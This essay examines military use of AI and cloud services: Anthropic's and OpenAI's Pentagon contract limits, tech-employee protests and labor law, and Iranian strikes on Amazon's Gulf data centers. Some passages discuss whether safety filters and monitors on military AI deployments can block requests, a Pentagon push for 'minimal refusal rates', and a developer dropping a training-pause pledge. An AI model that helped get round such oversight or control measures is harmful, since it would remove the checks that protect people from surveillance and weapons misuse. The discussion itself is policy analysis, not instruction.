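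### How the two designs compare

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a use is allowed? | Anthropic wrote the two bans in advance; the parties or a court would settle a dispute over their meaning | The department judges what is lawful; OpenAI decides what its safety stack blocks |
| Who can see a breach? | The department and its contractors, but not Anthropic | The department, and OpenAI to the extent that its classifiers and cleared staff detect it |
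| What follows a breach? | Anthropic can invoke the contract but cannot switch off a deployed model | The safety stack may block the request, and OpenAI can end the contract |

OpenAI's design makes breaches easier to detect. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to learn of a breach from a leak or an admission. OpenAI says its setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but outsiders cannot inspect the system to confirm this. An engineer with a security clearance who found a breach on a classified network also could not simply publish it.

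Anthropic's written prohibitions were clearer than OpenAI's contract on whether a use is allowed at all. If an analyst ran the Tulsa search, Anthropic could call it a breach even if it were legal, under a ban on mass surveillance that does not depend on existing law. Under OpenAI's contract, the department could argue that the search was lawful and that the amendment did not cover it, and OpenAI would have to rely on its filters.

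The contract's wording could also affect what the filters may block. According to thezvi, both sides fought over the wording because they believed that under an any-lawful-use contract a supplier could not build a system to refuse lawful requests. If that is right, a filter can block lawful requests only if the contract restricts them, and OpenAI's March amendment matters partly because it adds such a restriction. If OpenAI is right that it has full discretion over its safety stack, the filter can be stricter than the contract. The published excerpts do not show which is right.

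The Pentagon has wanted fewer refusals. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in records on OpenAI's earlier $200 million contract. OpenAI answered that the phrase was not in the final signed version, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). The request does not show what the department obtained, and it predates the classified agreement.

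Each company has criticized the other's design. In a memo to employees on February 27, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". The memo leaked, and he apologized for it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI claimed that other laboratories had weakened their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record largely supports that claim, since the monitor on Claude Gov could not block anything. But a filter's value depends on the rules it applies, and OpenAI's published rules on weapons let the department decide most of the substance.

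### Objections and replies

The government's main complaint is that limits like Anthropic's give a private company a veto. Supporters answer that a fixed prohibition, known before anyone signs, describes what the company is selling. Amodei acknowledged that the buyer can go elsewhere and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The department has also accepted such limits twice, from Anthropic in 2025 and, on commercial data, from OpenAI in March 2026. It is therefore hard for the department to claim that any restriction beyond the law is intolerable, unless officials read OpenAI's amendment as narrowly as the lawyer in Carson's hypothetical does.

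The missile scenario is harder to answer because a fixed ban on autonomous weapons could block a defense that everyone wants. Michael reasonably said that he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need. But if the company grants exceptions case by case, it gains the kind of say over operations that the government fears. A broad contractual exception for missile and drone defense would avoid much of this problem, although the two sides would have to agree on what counts as defense.

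Gilad Abiri, a law professor, shares the worry about private power but not the government's remedy. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), he credits Anthropic for resisting but argues that whether AI should identify bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and the public, and should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". Amodei's defense, in a CBS News interview, was that the law has not caught up and that for now developers are "the ones who see this technology on the front line". That argument justifies a temporary limit better than a permanent one. A statute would be better, but until Congress passes one, a company's limit can restrain uses that existing law permits.

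Critics also object that the terms are vague. "Mass surveillance" has no standard definition in American law, so a contractor could not easily tell whether searching ten thousand people's records would count. Supporters can reply that the parties knew their disagreement was specifically about bulk analysis of Americans' data and could have defined that practice. Although an undefined term may cover too much, one borrowed from a statute may exclude the practice that worried people, as Carson's reading of "surveillance" shows.

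Finally, a company may drop its limits when they become expensive. Abiri says voluntary principles last "until they become inconvenient", and cites OpenAI, which announced personalized advertising in ChatGPT after long presenting ads as a last resort. Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions during the negotiations. On February 24, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, it published a new version of its safety policy, in which it no longer promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the controls on it, according to Failure First (2026).

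Anthropic kept its last two restrictions even though doing so put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. That is better evidence of commitment than a published principle. But a supplier can loosen its terms whenever the customer agrees, and the people the limits protect, such as Americans whose data is in a commercial database, are not parties to the contract and may never learn that it has changed.

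## The case for refusing military work, and what employee protests have achieved

Some employees of AI and cloud companies see the weakness of these limits as a reason to do no military work at all. They argue that if a supplier cannot see how a military uses its model, and may loosen its own terms under pressure, the only promise it can keep by itself is not to sell. More than 600 Google employees made this argument in an April 2026 letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that Google could be sure of avoiding serious harm only if it chose "to reject any classified workloads", according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*.

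### The argument for refusal

Unlike a missile, a language model has many uses. It can summarize contracts or intercepted phone calls, and the supplier may never learn which it is doing. Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now told a United Nations internet forum in June 2025 that company audits fail for this reason, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #255 Update Required Fixing Tech Sectors Role in Conflict* (2025). A Google DeepMind researcher interviewed for Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) raised a technical concern, saying that Google sells general-purpose models that it has not trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons.

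Some employees object even to uses that don't directly harm anyone. One DeepMind worker said in a union statement, reported by The Verge, that purely administrative work for Israel still makes genocide "cheaper, faster, and more efficient". Automating paperwork does leave an army more people and money for fighting. But the same reasoning would rule out selling that army email or electricity, so it persuades only people who already think the army's whole campaign is wrong.

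That judgment is disputed. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Israeli military officials have said that their forces killed 70,000 people in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023, which killed about 1,200 Israelis. South Africa has accused Israel of genocide before the International Court of Justice, and Israel denies it. Employees have also objected to American operations. Alex Turner, the DeepMind scientist who criticized Google's Pentagon contract, pointed to US attacks off Venezuela that killed more than 150 people and that the government called legal. An accusation is not a legal finding, but any court ruling would come years after a company has to decide whether to sell.

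The employees also say that they never agreed to this work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently. When she joined, she did not know about Google's cloud contract with Israel. According to Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on a promise that its AI would never be used for military purposes.

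An employer can answer that its business may change and that unhappy staff may leave, but a researcher who leaves cannot take back what they have already contributed to a model. Still, lack of consent is a better argument for letting individuals decline certain projects than for making the whole company refuse, since many of their colleagues don't object.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Employees had their clearest success in the first of these disputes, over Project Maven, the Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google petitioned the company to cancel its Maven contract and promise never to build technology for war. Several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

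The protesters had several advantages. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed about 85,000 people at the time, so nearly one in twenty had signed, and the company had little military business to lose. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles.

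### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Breese writes that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Staff who ask Google to cut off the Israeli military are therefore asking it to break the contract, which is harder than declining to renew one.

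Google has said that the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military workloads. In 2022, The Intercept published training documents showing that Israeli ministries, including the defense ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. Both can be true, because a customer can have access to a tool without using it for weapons or intelligence, but outsiders cannot check how the ministries used the tools.

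In April 2024 employees in a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and fired 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week, saying each had taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings. The organizers said some had only been standing nearby. The fired workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector labor law, that Google had punished them for protected activity.

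Quieter methods did no better. In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5 percent of the division, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*, a Verge article. When Liguori returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles on internal channels, and she says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking its rules on aggressive language.

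### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A similar campaign at Microsoft, No Azure for Apartheid, sought to end the company's contracts with the Israeli military and have it disclose its ties to Israel. Fatafta told the UN forum that Microsoft had supplied Israeli defense units with 19,000 hours of engineering and consulting.

Microsoft fired two employees in October 2024 after they organized a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. In April 2025 two others interrupted its fiftieth anniversary event, and both soon lost their jobs. That August, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four more employees over that sit-in and other protests on its campus.

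Microsoft said in May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft investigated and in September cut off some of that unit's services. Employees had demanded something like this for more than a year, but the company acted only after reporters produced evidence of a specific use. It did not end its other work for the Israeli military.

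### Letters and resignations at Google in 2026

Turner began with a small group of influential people because he doubted Google would mind losing a hundred ordinary engineers. In late February, about 250 DeepMind and research staff signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped Dean would threaten to leave if Google accepted an any-lawful-use clause.

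He also wrote a 25-page counterproposal. It would have barred autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not specific targets, while permitting uses such as missile defense. The chief scientist would have appointed a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, and AI staff would have learned each year of any decisions that executives had overruled. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told Turner to have two policy officials evaluate the plan. Turner resigned after Google signed in April. By his account, the officials had not given him an assessment by then.

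The letter from more than 600 employees reached Pichai just before the contract became public. At least 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly. Beatrice Nolan reported that Google responded with a memo saying it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so. The DeepMind researcher she interviewed said that the letter had around a thousand signatures by early May, and that many staff didn't know about the contract because Google had never announced it internally.

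Alphabet now employs roughly 190,000 people, so a thousand signers is about one employee in two hundred. For comparison, 4,500 workers signed a July petition for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Fear of losing their jobs may explain part of the gap. Laura Nolan thinks layoffs have made tech workers less willing to confront their employers. Unlike in 2018, Google could also point out that its competitors had signed similar agreements.

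More resignations followed. Mayrhofer, a Google security director, announced his departure in June (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). He described himself as a pacifist who had long ago decided not to contribute to offensive military activity, according to People Matters. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in October because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work. Liguori, who had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, formally resigned on October 20. She told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she could not stay at a company that would help to kill people.

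None of these departures changed the contract. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces a BBC report in which an unnamed DeepMind employee predicted that people early in their careers would fill the vacancies. If so, each resignation leaves fewer people inside to object to the next contract. Dean had also left Google by August, but Turner acknowledges that no public information connects this to the Pentagon. So nobody has tested what a public threat from someone that valuable, made before the signing, would have achieved.

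Liguori did win a concession on another matter. Google's employment contracts barred DeepMind researchers from ever disparaging the company, and she criticized it anyway. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize Google after leaving. That makes it safer for former employees to describe what they saw, which matters when the military contracts are secret.

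### OpenAI's staff and the brief for Anthropic

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February led to dissent among its employees, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee, according to Fortune's Beatrice Nolan. Sam Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic", and the March amendment followed within days, so this protest, unlike those at Google, changed the terms of a contract. The employees deserve only part of the credit, because customers and lawyers were also complaining.

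Employees of OpenAI and Google then signed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic's legal challenge. The nonprofit Protect Democracy organized the brief. According to Turner, the signers said that as experts they found Anthropic's technical and policy concerns legitimate. Turner persuaded Dean to sign and urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name. Google did not, although Microsoft filed its own.

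The signers filed their brief in the federal appeals court in Washington on March 13, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September that court ruled against Anthropic, which asked for a rehearing in October. The brief had a more noticeable effect on Google's negotiations. In a New York Times article that Turner quotes, a former official said the signatures had added to some Pentagon officials' fear that Google might back out of military work again. Google still signed an agreement about six weeks later. A protest that makes a company look unreliable to the military gives staff some leverage but also gives executives a reason to keep them quiet.

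### The union drive at DeepMind

In May 2026 DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognize the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as their joint representatives. The CWU said the employees wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Some news outlets reported in headlines that 98 percent of staff had voted for recognition, but the figure referred to CWU members at DeepMind. Google told Fortune (2026) that no vote to unionize had taken place.

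Google declined on May 20 to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, the public mediation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The unions found the talks empty, and on November 12 they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot if it finds enough support among the workers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. Staff expect a ballot of 1,000 to 1,200 people in the coming months.

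The organizers want a contract that lets employees refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology for automated killing or indiscriminate surveillance. According to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Google's lawyers reply that the law entitles a union to bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which customers the company serves. Steinhorn, who writes a newsletter sympathetic to labor, thinks the staff are hard to replace and that Google fears losing them. That would give them bargaining power regardless of the law, if enough of them care about the issue to use it.

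### What AI professionals think of defense work

Surveys suggest that most AI professionals do not share the protesters' position, although many dislike lethal uses. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed about 160 AI professionals in US industry for a 2020 report. Most felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, and they were more willing when a project had a humanitarian purpose. The sample was small, and people who dislike the military may have been more or less likely than others to answer.

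A larger 2022 study by RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, had a similar result. Software engineers at three large Silicon Valley companies were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but about a third were uncomfortable with lethal ones. The engineers also had little trust in the leaders of technology companies. Bowne questioned business decision-makers at AI firms, who don't usually write the letters.

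All three studies predate the war in Gaza and the 2026 contracts, so opinions may have moved in either direction. Signature counts are a poor substitute for newer studies, because some people who agree with a letter are afraid to sign it and others never hear of it. If the results still hold, only a minority of a company's staff would want it to refuse all military work, and many more would be satisfied if it let people decline work on weapons.

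### What labor law protects

Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The First Amendment doesn't protect them from a private employer, because it restrains only the government. Their main federal protection is the National Labor Relations Act, which covers group action for employees' "mutual aid or protection" whether or not they have a union. The Supreme Court ruled in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that such action can include support for political causes that affect them as employees.

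A letter demanding the right to decline weapons projects, or protection from retaliation, therefore has a fair chance of being covered by the act, much better than a letter that says only that Israel should not have cloud services. Employees who occupy an office and refuse to leave can lose protection even if the act covers their cause. The act generally does not cover managers who supervise others, which would exclude many of the directors who signed the Google letter.

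An American pacifist may have more success acting individually. Employers must accommodate religious beliefs unless doing so would substantially burden the business, and federal guidelines extend this protection to moral convictions held as strongly as religious ones. A pacifist could ask to move to another project but could not make the company cancel a contract.

British law gives a union that wins a ballot the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google's legal argument therefore seems sound, although an employer may agree to discuss more. Strikes have legal protection only if they mainly concern matters such as working conditions or duties, so a strike for a right to refuse certain tasks would be legally safer than one against the Israeli contract. British law also prohibits discrimination over philosophical beliefs, which can include pacifism, but an employer may still discipline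 someone for how they express a belief. A new law has given unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

Germany protects individual conscience more directly. Once employees have worked for six months at a firm with more than ten staff, their employer needs a legally recognized reason to dismiss them. In 1989 the Federal Labor Court ruled on a case in which doctors at a drug company had refused to help develop an anti-nausea drug because the company had discussed its possible use in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work, but may dismiss the employee if it has no other work for them. German workers still cannot lawfully strike to make their employer drop a customer, because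 strikes must be over matters that a collective agreement can regulate.

### Whether refusal hands the work to someone worse

The most practical objection to refusing is that another company will do the work with fewer scruples. Palantir took over Maven after Google left, and OpenAI reached its agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Google signed two months later, on terms that look weaker than OpenAI's, according to Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI. The military lost some time changing suppliers, but it ended up with several models and fewer restrictions.

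This is strong evidence that one company's refusal does not keep AI from a military that wants it, but weaker evidence that a careful company does any good by staying. Google signed away any power to veto operations despite its published principles, its ethics review and hundreds of worried employees. Turner concludes that the executives who defend keeping "a seat at the table" can point to few results. A careful supplier might still build a more reliable model, which would matter to the people near a target, but nobody outside the classified networks can compare the suppliers' errors.

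The objection also becomes self-fulfilling if every company uses it, since each new contract makes it easier for the next company to call refusal pointless. Joint refusal by all the leading developers would be much harder to work around. The DeepMind organizers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy their union, but no union there could bind Palantir or xAI.

None of this settles the matter for a pacifist like Mayrhofer, who can decline to help with an attack without believing that refusing will prevent it. But campaigners who promise that refusal will save lives have to show that it changes what the military can do. They have a better chance of showing this for specialized projects, such as the drone swarm competition that Google left in February, than for general-purpose models, because a weapon needs engineers willing to design it, while the Pentagon can now choose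 among several companies' chatbots.

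## The case for keeping military and civilian systems apart

A cloud company can also keep its military customers but run their work on separate systems. People who favor this worry less about how an army uses the technology than about the other customers, who did not choose to share servers or a building with an army. The danger was mostly theoretical until March 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf and ordinary customers lost services and, in some cases, their data.

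### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Amazon's cloud customers in the United Arab Emirates started to lose service. Amazon first said that "objects" had hit a data center and caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. About 60 of its services in the region soon went down.

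A day later Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE, and that another had damaged a site in Bahrain when it came down nearby. The strikes badly impaired two of the three availability zones in the UAE region and one zone in Bahrain. They damaged buildings and cut the power, and in some places the water used to put out fires caused further damage, according to Amazon's status updates in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

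Some services also failed in the Emirati zone that the drones had missed, because they relied on the other two. Customers had trouble with virtual servers, file storage and databases, and with the console they needed to move their work elsewhere. Three large Emirati banks, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake and the ride-hailing app Careem reported outages, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). Abuwasel, a lawyer who litigates in the Emirates, adds that many affected companies had little business in the Middle East and hadn't known that their work ran there.

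The damage grew over the following weeks. By March 24 a second Bahrain zone was failing, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), an incident log from Alkira, a company that depends on Amazon's cloud. Around April 1, missiles struck a building in Bahrain that housed Amazon equipment and belonged to the telephone company Batelco (Kanchwala, *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services*, 2026). An internal Amazon memo then described some zones in both countries as "hard down" and gave no date for recovery, according to Tom's Hardware.

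The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July. On July 21 Iran's Revolutionary Guard said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Nobody could independently verify this at the time, according to Aaj TV's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026) reports that Bloomberg later found damage at two sites in satellite images, which did not show how severe it was.

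On September 15 Amazon said it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or only in mec1-az2, one of its three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two. Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It did not say how many had permanently lost data.

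### Why a copy in a second zone was not enough

Suppose three small companies in Bahrain keep their records on Amazon's cloud. The companies are invented, but the dates and failures are real. A pharmacy chain keeps everything in the zone that failed on March 2. A travel agency pays for a second running copy in another Bahrain zone. A freight company does the same and also sends a copy of its database to Frankfurt every night.

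On March 2 the pharmacy goes offline. If it has saved snapshots of its disks, it can restart in another zone, as Amazon advised that morning, because Amazon stores snapshots for the region as a whole. The travel agency switches to its second copy and keeps taking bookings. Up to this point the design works as Amazon intended. Less than a day later, though, Amazon told customers to consider moving out of its Middle East regions altogether.

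Three weeks later the second zone fails, and in April the whole region goes offline, so the travel agency can reach neither of its two copies. It could have avoided this by sending its data abroad in March, but a small company without a technical team might well have thought two copies were enough. In September the loss becomes permanent for the agency, and also for the pharmacy if it rebuilt its systems only in Bahrain. The freight company restores the Frankfurt copy and loses at most a day of orders.

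In the UAE, the travel agency might have had no warning. If its copies had been in the two zones that the drones hit, it would have lost access to both on the first day.

Suppose, again with invented odds, that each zone has one chance in a thousand of a long failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, two particular zones will both fail in the same year about once in a million years. If the cause is a war, and an enemy who has hit one zone has an even chance of hitting the other, both will fail about once in two thousand years. The second copy then halves the risk instead of cutting it a thousandfold.

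Storing copies of data far apart would normally help protect them, but Chan (2026) reports that Amazon's zones within a region are no more than 100 kilometers apart. This keeps the copies synchronized but puts them all within reach of the same drones. A copy in Amazon's other Gulf region would not have been much safer, since Iran damaged both regions within about a day.

Some customers moved their systems in time. Careem did so overnight and resumed work, according to daily.dev's summary of an Ars Technica article. Not every company has Careem's engineering capacity, and some may not have been free to move.

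### Whether the law kept the data at home

Most companies that keep their data in one region do so because a second one costs money, but in the Gulf the law may be another reason. Governments there require some public-sector data to stay inside the country, and Abuwasel writes that the rule also affects accountants, logistics firms and IT vendors that want government contracts. A company under such a rule may have kept its backup in the same region as the original, and moving the data abroad in an emergency could break the law. Amazon allowed for this when it recommended regions in the United States, Europe or Asia "as appropriate for your latency and data residency requirements".

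How often this happened is unknown. Neither Abuwasel nor Amazon names a customer that lost data because the law forbade a foreign copy. A residency rule doesn't stop a company from keeping a second copy with another provider in the same country. Google and Oracle run data centers in the UAE, as Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* notes, and a hospital can keep a backup on its own premises. That copy would still have been in a country under bombardment, but it would have survived the loss of Amazon's zone.

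Governments can fix this problem more cheaply than companies can. Ukraine changed its rules shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 so that state data could move to foreign clouds. A Gulf government could write a similar exception that takes effect when fighting starts and requires foreign hosts to encrypt the data and return it afterwards.

### What states owe their civilians

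The law of armed conflict binds the side under attack as well as the attacker. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, which the UAE and Bahrain have joined, requires states in a conflict to take passive precautions. To the maximum extent feasible, they must try to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other steps to protect civilians, such as building shelters. Customary law contains a similar duty. If a state neglects this duty, its enemy must still follow the rules on attack.

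For most of the past century, keeping military and civilian systems apart meant keeping ammunition depots out of towns. Separation is harder when a bank and an intelligence unit can rent the same server. *Clouds of war* (2026), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), leaves open whether feasible precautions would require strict physical separation of civilian data centers from military ones or added measures to secure them. It also leaves open how to divide the work among the state that hosts a data center, the state that benefits from it and the company that runs it.

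That division matters because none of the three can keep military and civilian systems apart alone. The Emirati government controls the land and could make operators disclose which buildings do military work. If the Pentagon rented servers there, it would decide where its own work ran, but Emirati banks are not civilians under American control, so the duty would hardly apply to the Pentagon. Only the company knows which customers share which machines, but it is not a party to the conflict, so the duty does not bind it directly.

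"Feasible" is also open to interpretation. States generally take it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Nobody can build a second data center in the middle of a war, so the important choices come years earlier, when a government licenses a site or signs a cloud contract. The UAE is now considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would protect military and civilian customers alike. But UNIDIR points out that large data centers can be the size of small cities, which makes them hard to hide and extremely costly to protect.

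### What the Red Cross wants from companies

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further than UNIDIR. Its working paper *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) asks governments to adopt measures such as separating the infrastructure used in military operations from the infrastructure that civilians use, physically or technically, "to the extent feasible". The ICRC sees a real risk that an enemy will treat a technology company's buildings and staff as targets once the company serves an army. An attack would then also harm civilians who depend on the same systems.

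*From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), three of whose five authors work for the ICRC, calls on companies that serve a party to a war to learn the relevant law, work out how their services may expose their staff, property and customers to harm, and take effective measures against that harm. It also calls on them to separate the assets that militaries use from those that civilians use, as far as feasible. The law already requires attackers to weigh and reduce civilian harm, so an attacker who can hit the military part alone has a much weaker excuse for hitting the rest.

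The digital rights group SMEX calls for "a clear firewall" between military and civilian uses, through both government regulation and company policy. It also wants governments and data center operators to be open about what happens inside data centers.

Lawyers in this field also want companies to warn civilian customers who share servers with a military. Without that warning, a bank can't decide whether to pay for a backup copy of its data in another region. But military contracts are often secret, and an enemy could learn as much from a warning as the bank would. A cloud company could avoid some of this problem by certifying certain regions as free of military operations, though an enemy could then look more closely at the regions without a certificate.

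The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set the broadest standard. Under them, companies should look for harm to people that their business causes, contributes to or is directly linked to, and prevent or reduce it. In war zones, UN experts want "heightened" due diligence, in which the company also studies the conflict and its own effect on it. Before accepting military work in a region, a cloud company would ask who might attack the site, which hospitals and banks rely on it, and whether those hospitals and banks have backups elsewhere.

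The Guiding Principles apply less clearly to the Gulf strikes. Iran launched the drones, and Amazon contributed to the harm only if it put military work in the buildings they hit, which nobody has shown publicly. But Amazon knew it was running banks' systems from a region where war was possible, and that is reason enough to check whether customers understood what a second zone would and would not protect them from.

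Few of these demands are law:

| Measure | Who is responsible | Whether it is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible precautions against the effects of attacks | States that are parties to the conflict | Yes, but only as far as feasible |
| Separating military from civilian workloads | Companies, or states that order it | Only where a law, license or contract requires it |
| Warning civilian customers | Companies | Generally a recommendation |
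| Heightened due diligence | Companies | A recommendation, though some countries have made parts of due diligence law, as France did for its largest companies in 2017 |
| Restoring service and data | The cloud company | Only as far as the customer's contract says |

A government can make a recommendation binding on companies by requiring it in contracts. Bidders for the Pentagon's next cloud contract already have to show how they would separate and encrypt military data. But that rule protects the military's secrets, and encryption does not keep a bank's systems running if the data center they depend on is destroyed.

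### Who paid for the damage

Amazon's standard customer agreement excuses the company from liability for failures caused by events beyond its reasonable control, including war. It also makes customers responsible for backing up their own data. Amazon offers service credits when a service falls below its promised uptime, but with a similar exception. Large customers may negotiate better terms. A small customer that kept all its data in Bahrain probably has no claim under the contract for its lost records.

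Amazon waived usage charges for March, worth an estimated $150 million, and was still not billing customers two months later, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. This spared customers from paying for servers they couldn't use, but it did not cover lost sales, lost data or the cost of an emergency move.

Local law may protect customers better than their contracts do. Abuwasel cites a 2017 ruling by Dubai's courts against an airline operator that had canceled a charter flight when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the 2015 war in Yemen. The courts held that the operator had promised a result and not delivered it, and that it could not call the disruption unforeseeable because it had signed the contract during an active war. Abuwasel thinks Gulf courts are likely to treat a strike on a data center the same way and make cloud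 companies refund their clients in full.

The comparison is weaker for customers who signed up before the bombing began. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirati one in 2022, and a judge might find that an unprecedented drone attack on a data center was harder to foresee than an airspace closure during a war. Cloud contracts also often specify the law and courts of another country. A refund would mostly give customers what Amazon has already given them.

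Customers could argue that an attack is not wholly beyond a company's control if the company's own military work attracted it. Unlike an earthquake, an attack may be more likely because of who else uses the building's servers. To make this argument in court, a customer would have to prove that the building was used for military work, and only the company and the military would have the records.

Insurance is unlikely to cover a company's losses from an attack. Standard policies for property damage and business interruption frequently exclude acts of war, as Abuwasel notes, and special war-risk policies are complex and often disputed. Suing Iran looks hopeless. In 1923 an arbitration tribunal rejected a claim by a British telegraph company whose cables the US Navy had cut during the Spanish-American War. It held that a state owes no compensation for property it destroys in a legitimate act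 of war. The telegraph company, too, had carried official messages for the enemy.

Amazon paid for its buildings and lost its fees, while customers bore most of the losses the outage caused their own businesses. That leaves the company with little financial reason to separate its military and civilian systems to protect customers. It may even gain from an attack, because frightened customers will pay for backups in more regions. Amazon's shares rose about 3 percent after the attack, and Abuwasel reports that analysts expect this kind of spending to increase cloud revenue.

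### How far apart, and at what cost

Cloud companies use software to stop customers from reading each other's files, and they can reserve machines for one customer. Both methods protect secrets but do little against a missile. In the Gulf, fire, water and power cuts damaged equipment that no drone had touched, and the Bahrain site suffered from a strike that landed nearby. Separate rooms would not have helped, and neighboring buildings on the same power supply might not have either. To protect civilians from an attack, a company has to put military work at a different site, some distance away.

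The Batelco building complicates this separation because cloud companies sometimes rent space in data centers owned by others, where other tenants run their own servers. Amazon could move every military customer out of its own halls and still have its civilian customers next door to another company's military client.

The military could take its servers with it instead. In 2023 Amazon introduced a modular data center for Pentagon customers, a shipping container with its own servers and cooling that can travel by truck, ship or cargo plane. Microsoft had launched a similar product in 2020. Such a unit can be placed on a military base, which is already a target, and connect by satellite when there is no cable. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, far more than a container can hold, but a few racks of modern servers can run a model that is already trained. An analyst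 using the model to sort intelligence reports might not notice whether it was running in a container or a large data center.

The main loss from separation would be flexibility. A military that shares a commercial cloud can rent thousands of extra servers in the first week of a war and give them back later. One with its own servers has to buy enough for its busiest week and leave many of them idle the rest of the time. UNIDIR says only commercial cloud companies can currently manage computing on the scale that modern operations need. AI chips are also scarce, and hospitals and laboratories can't use the ones in idle military servers.

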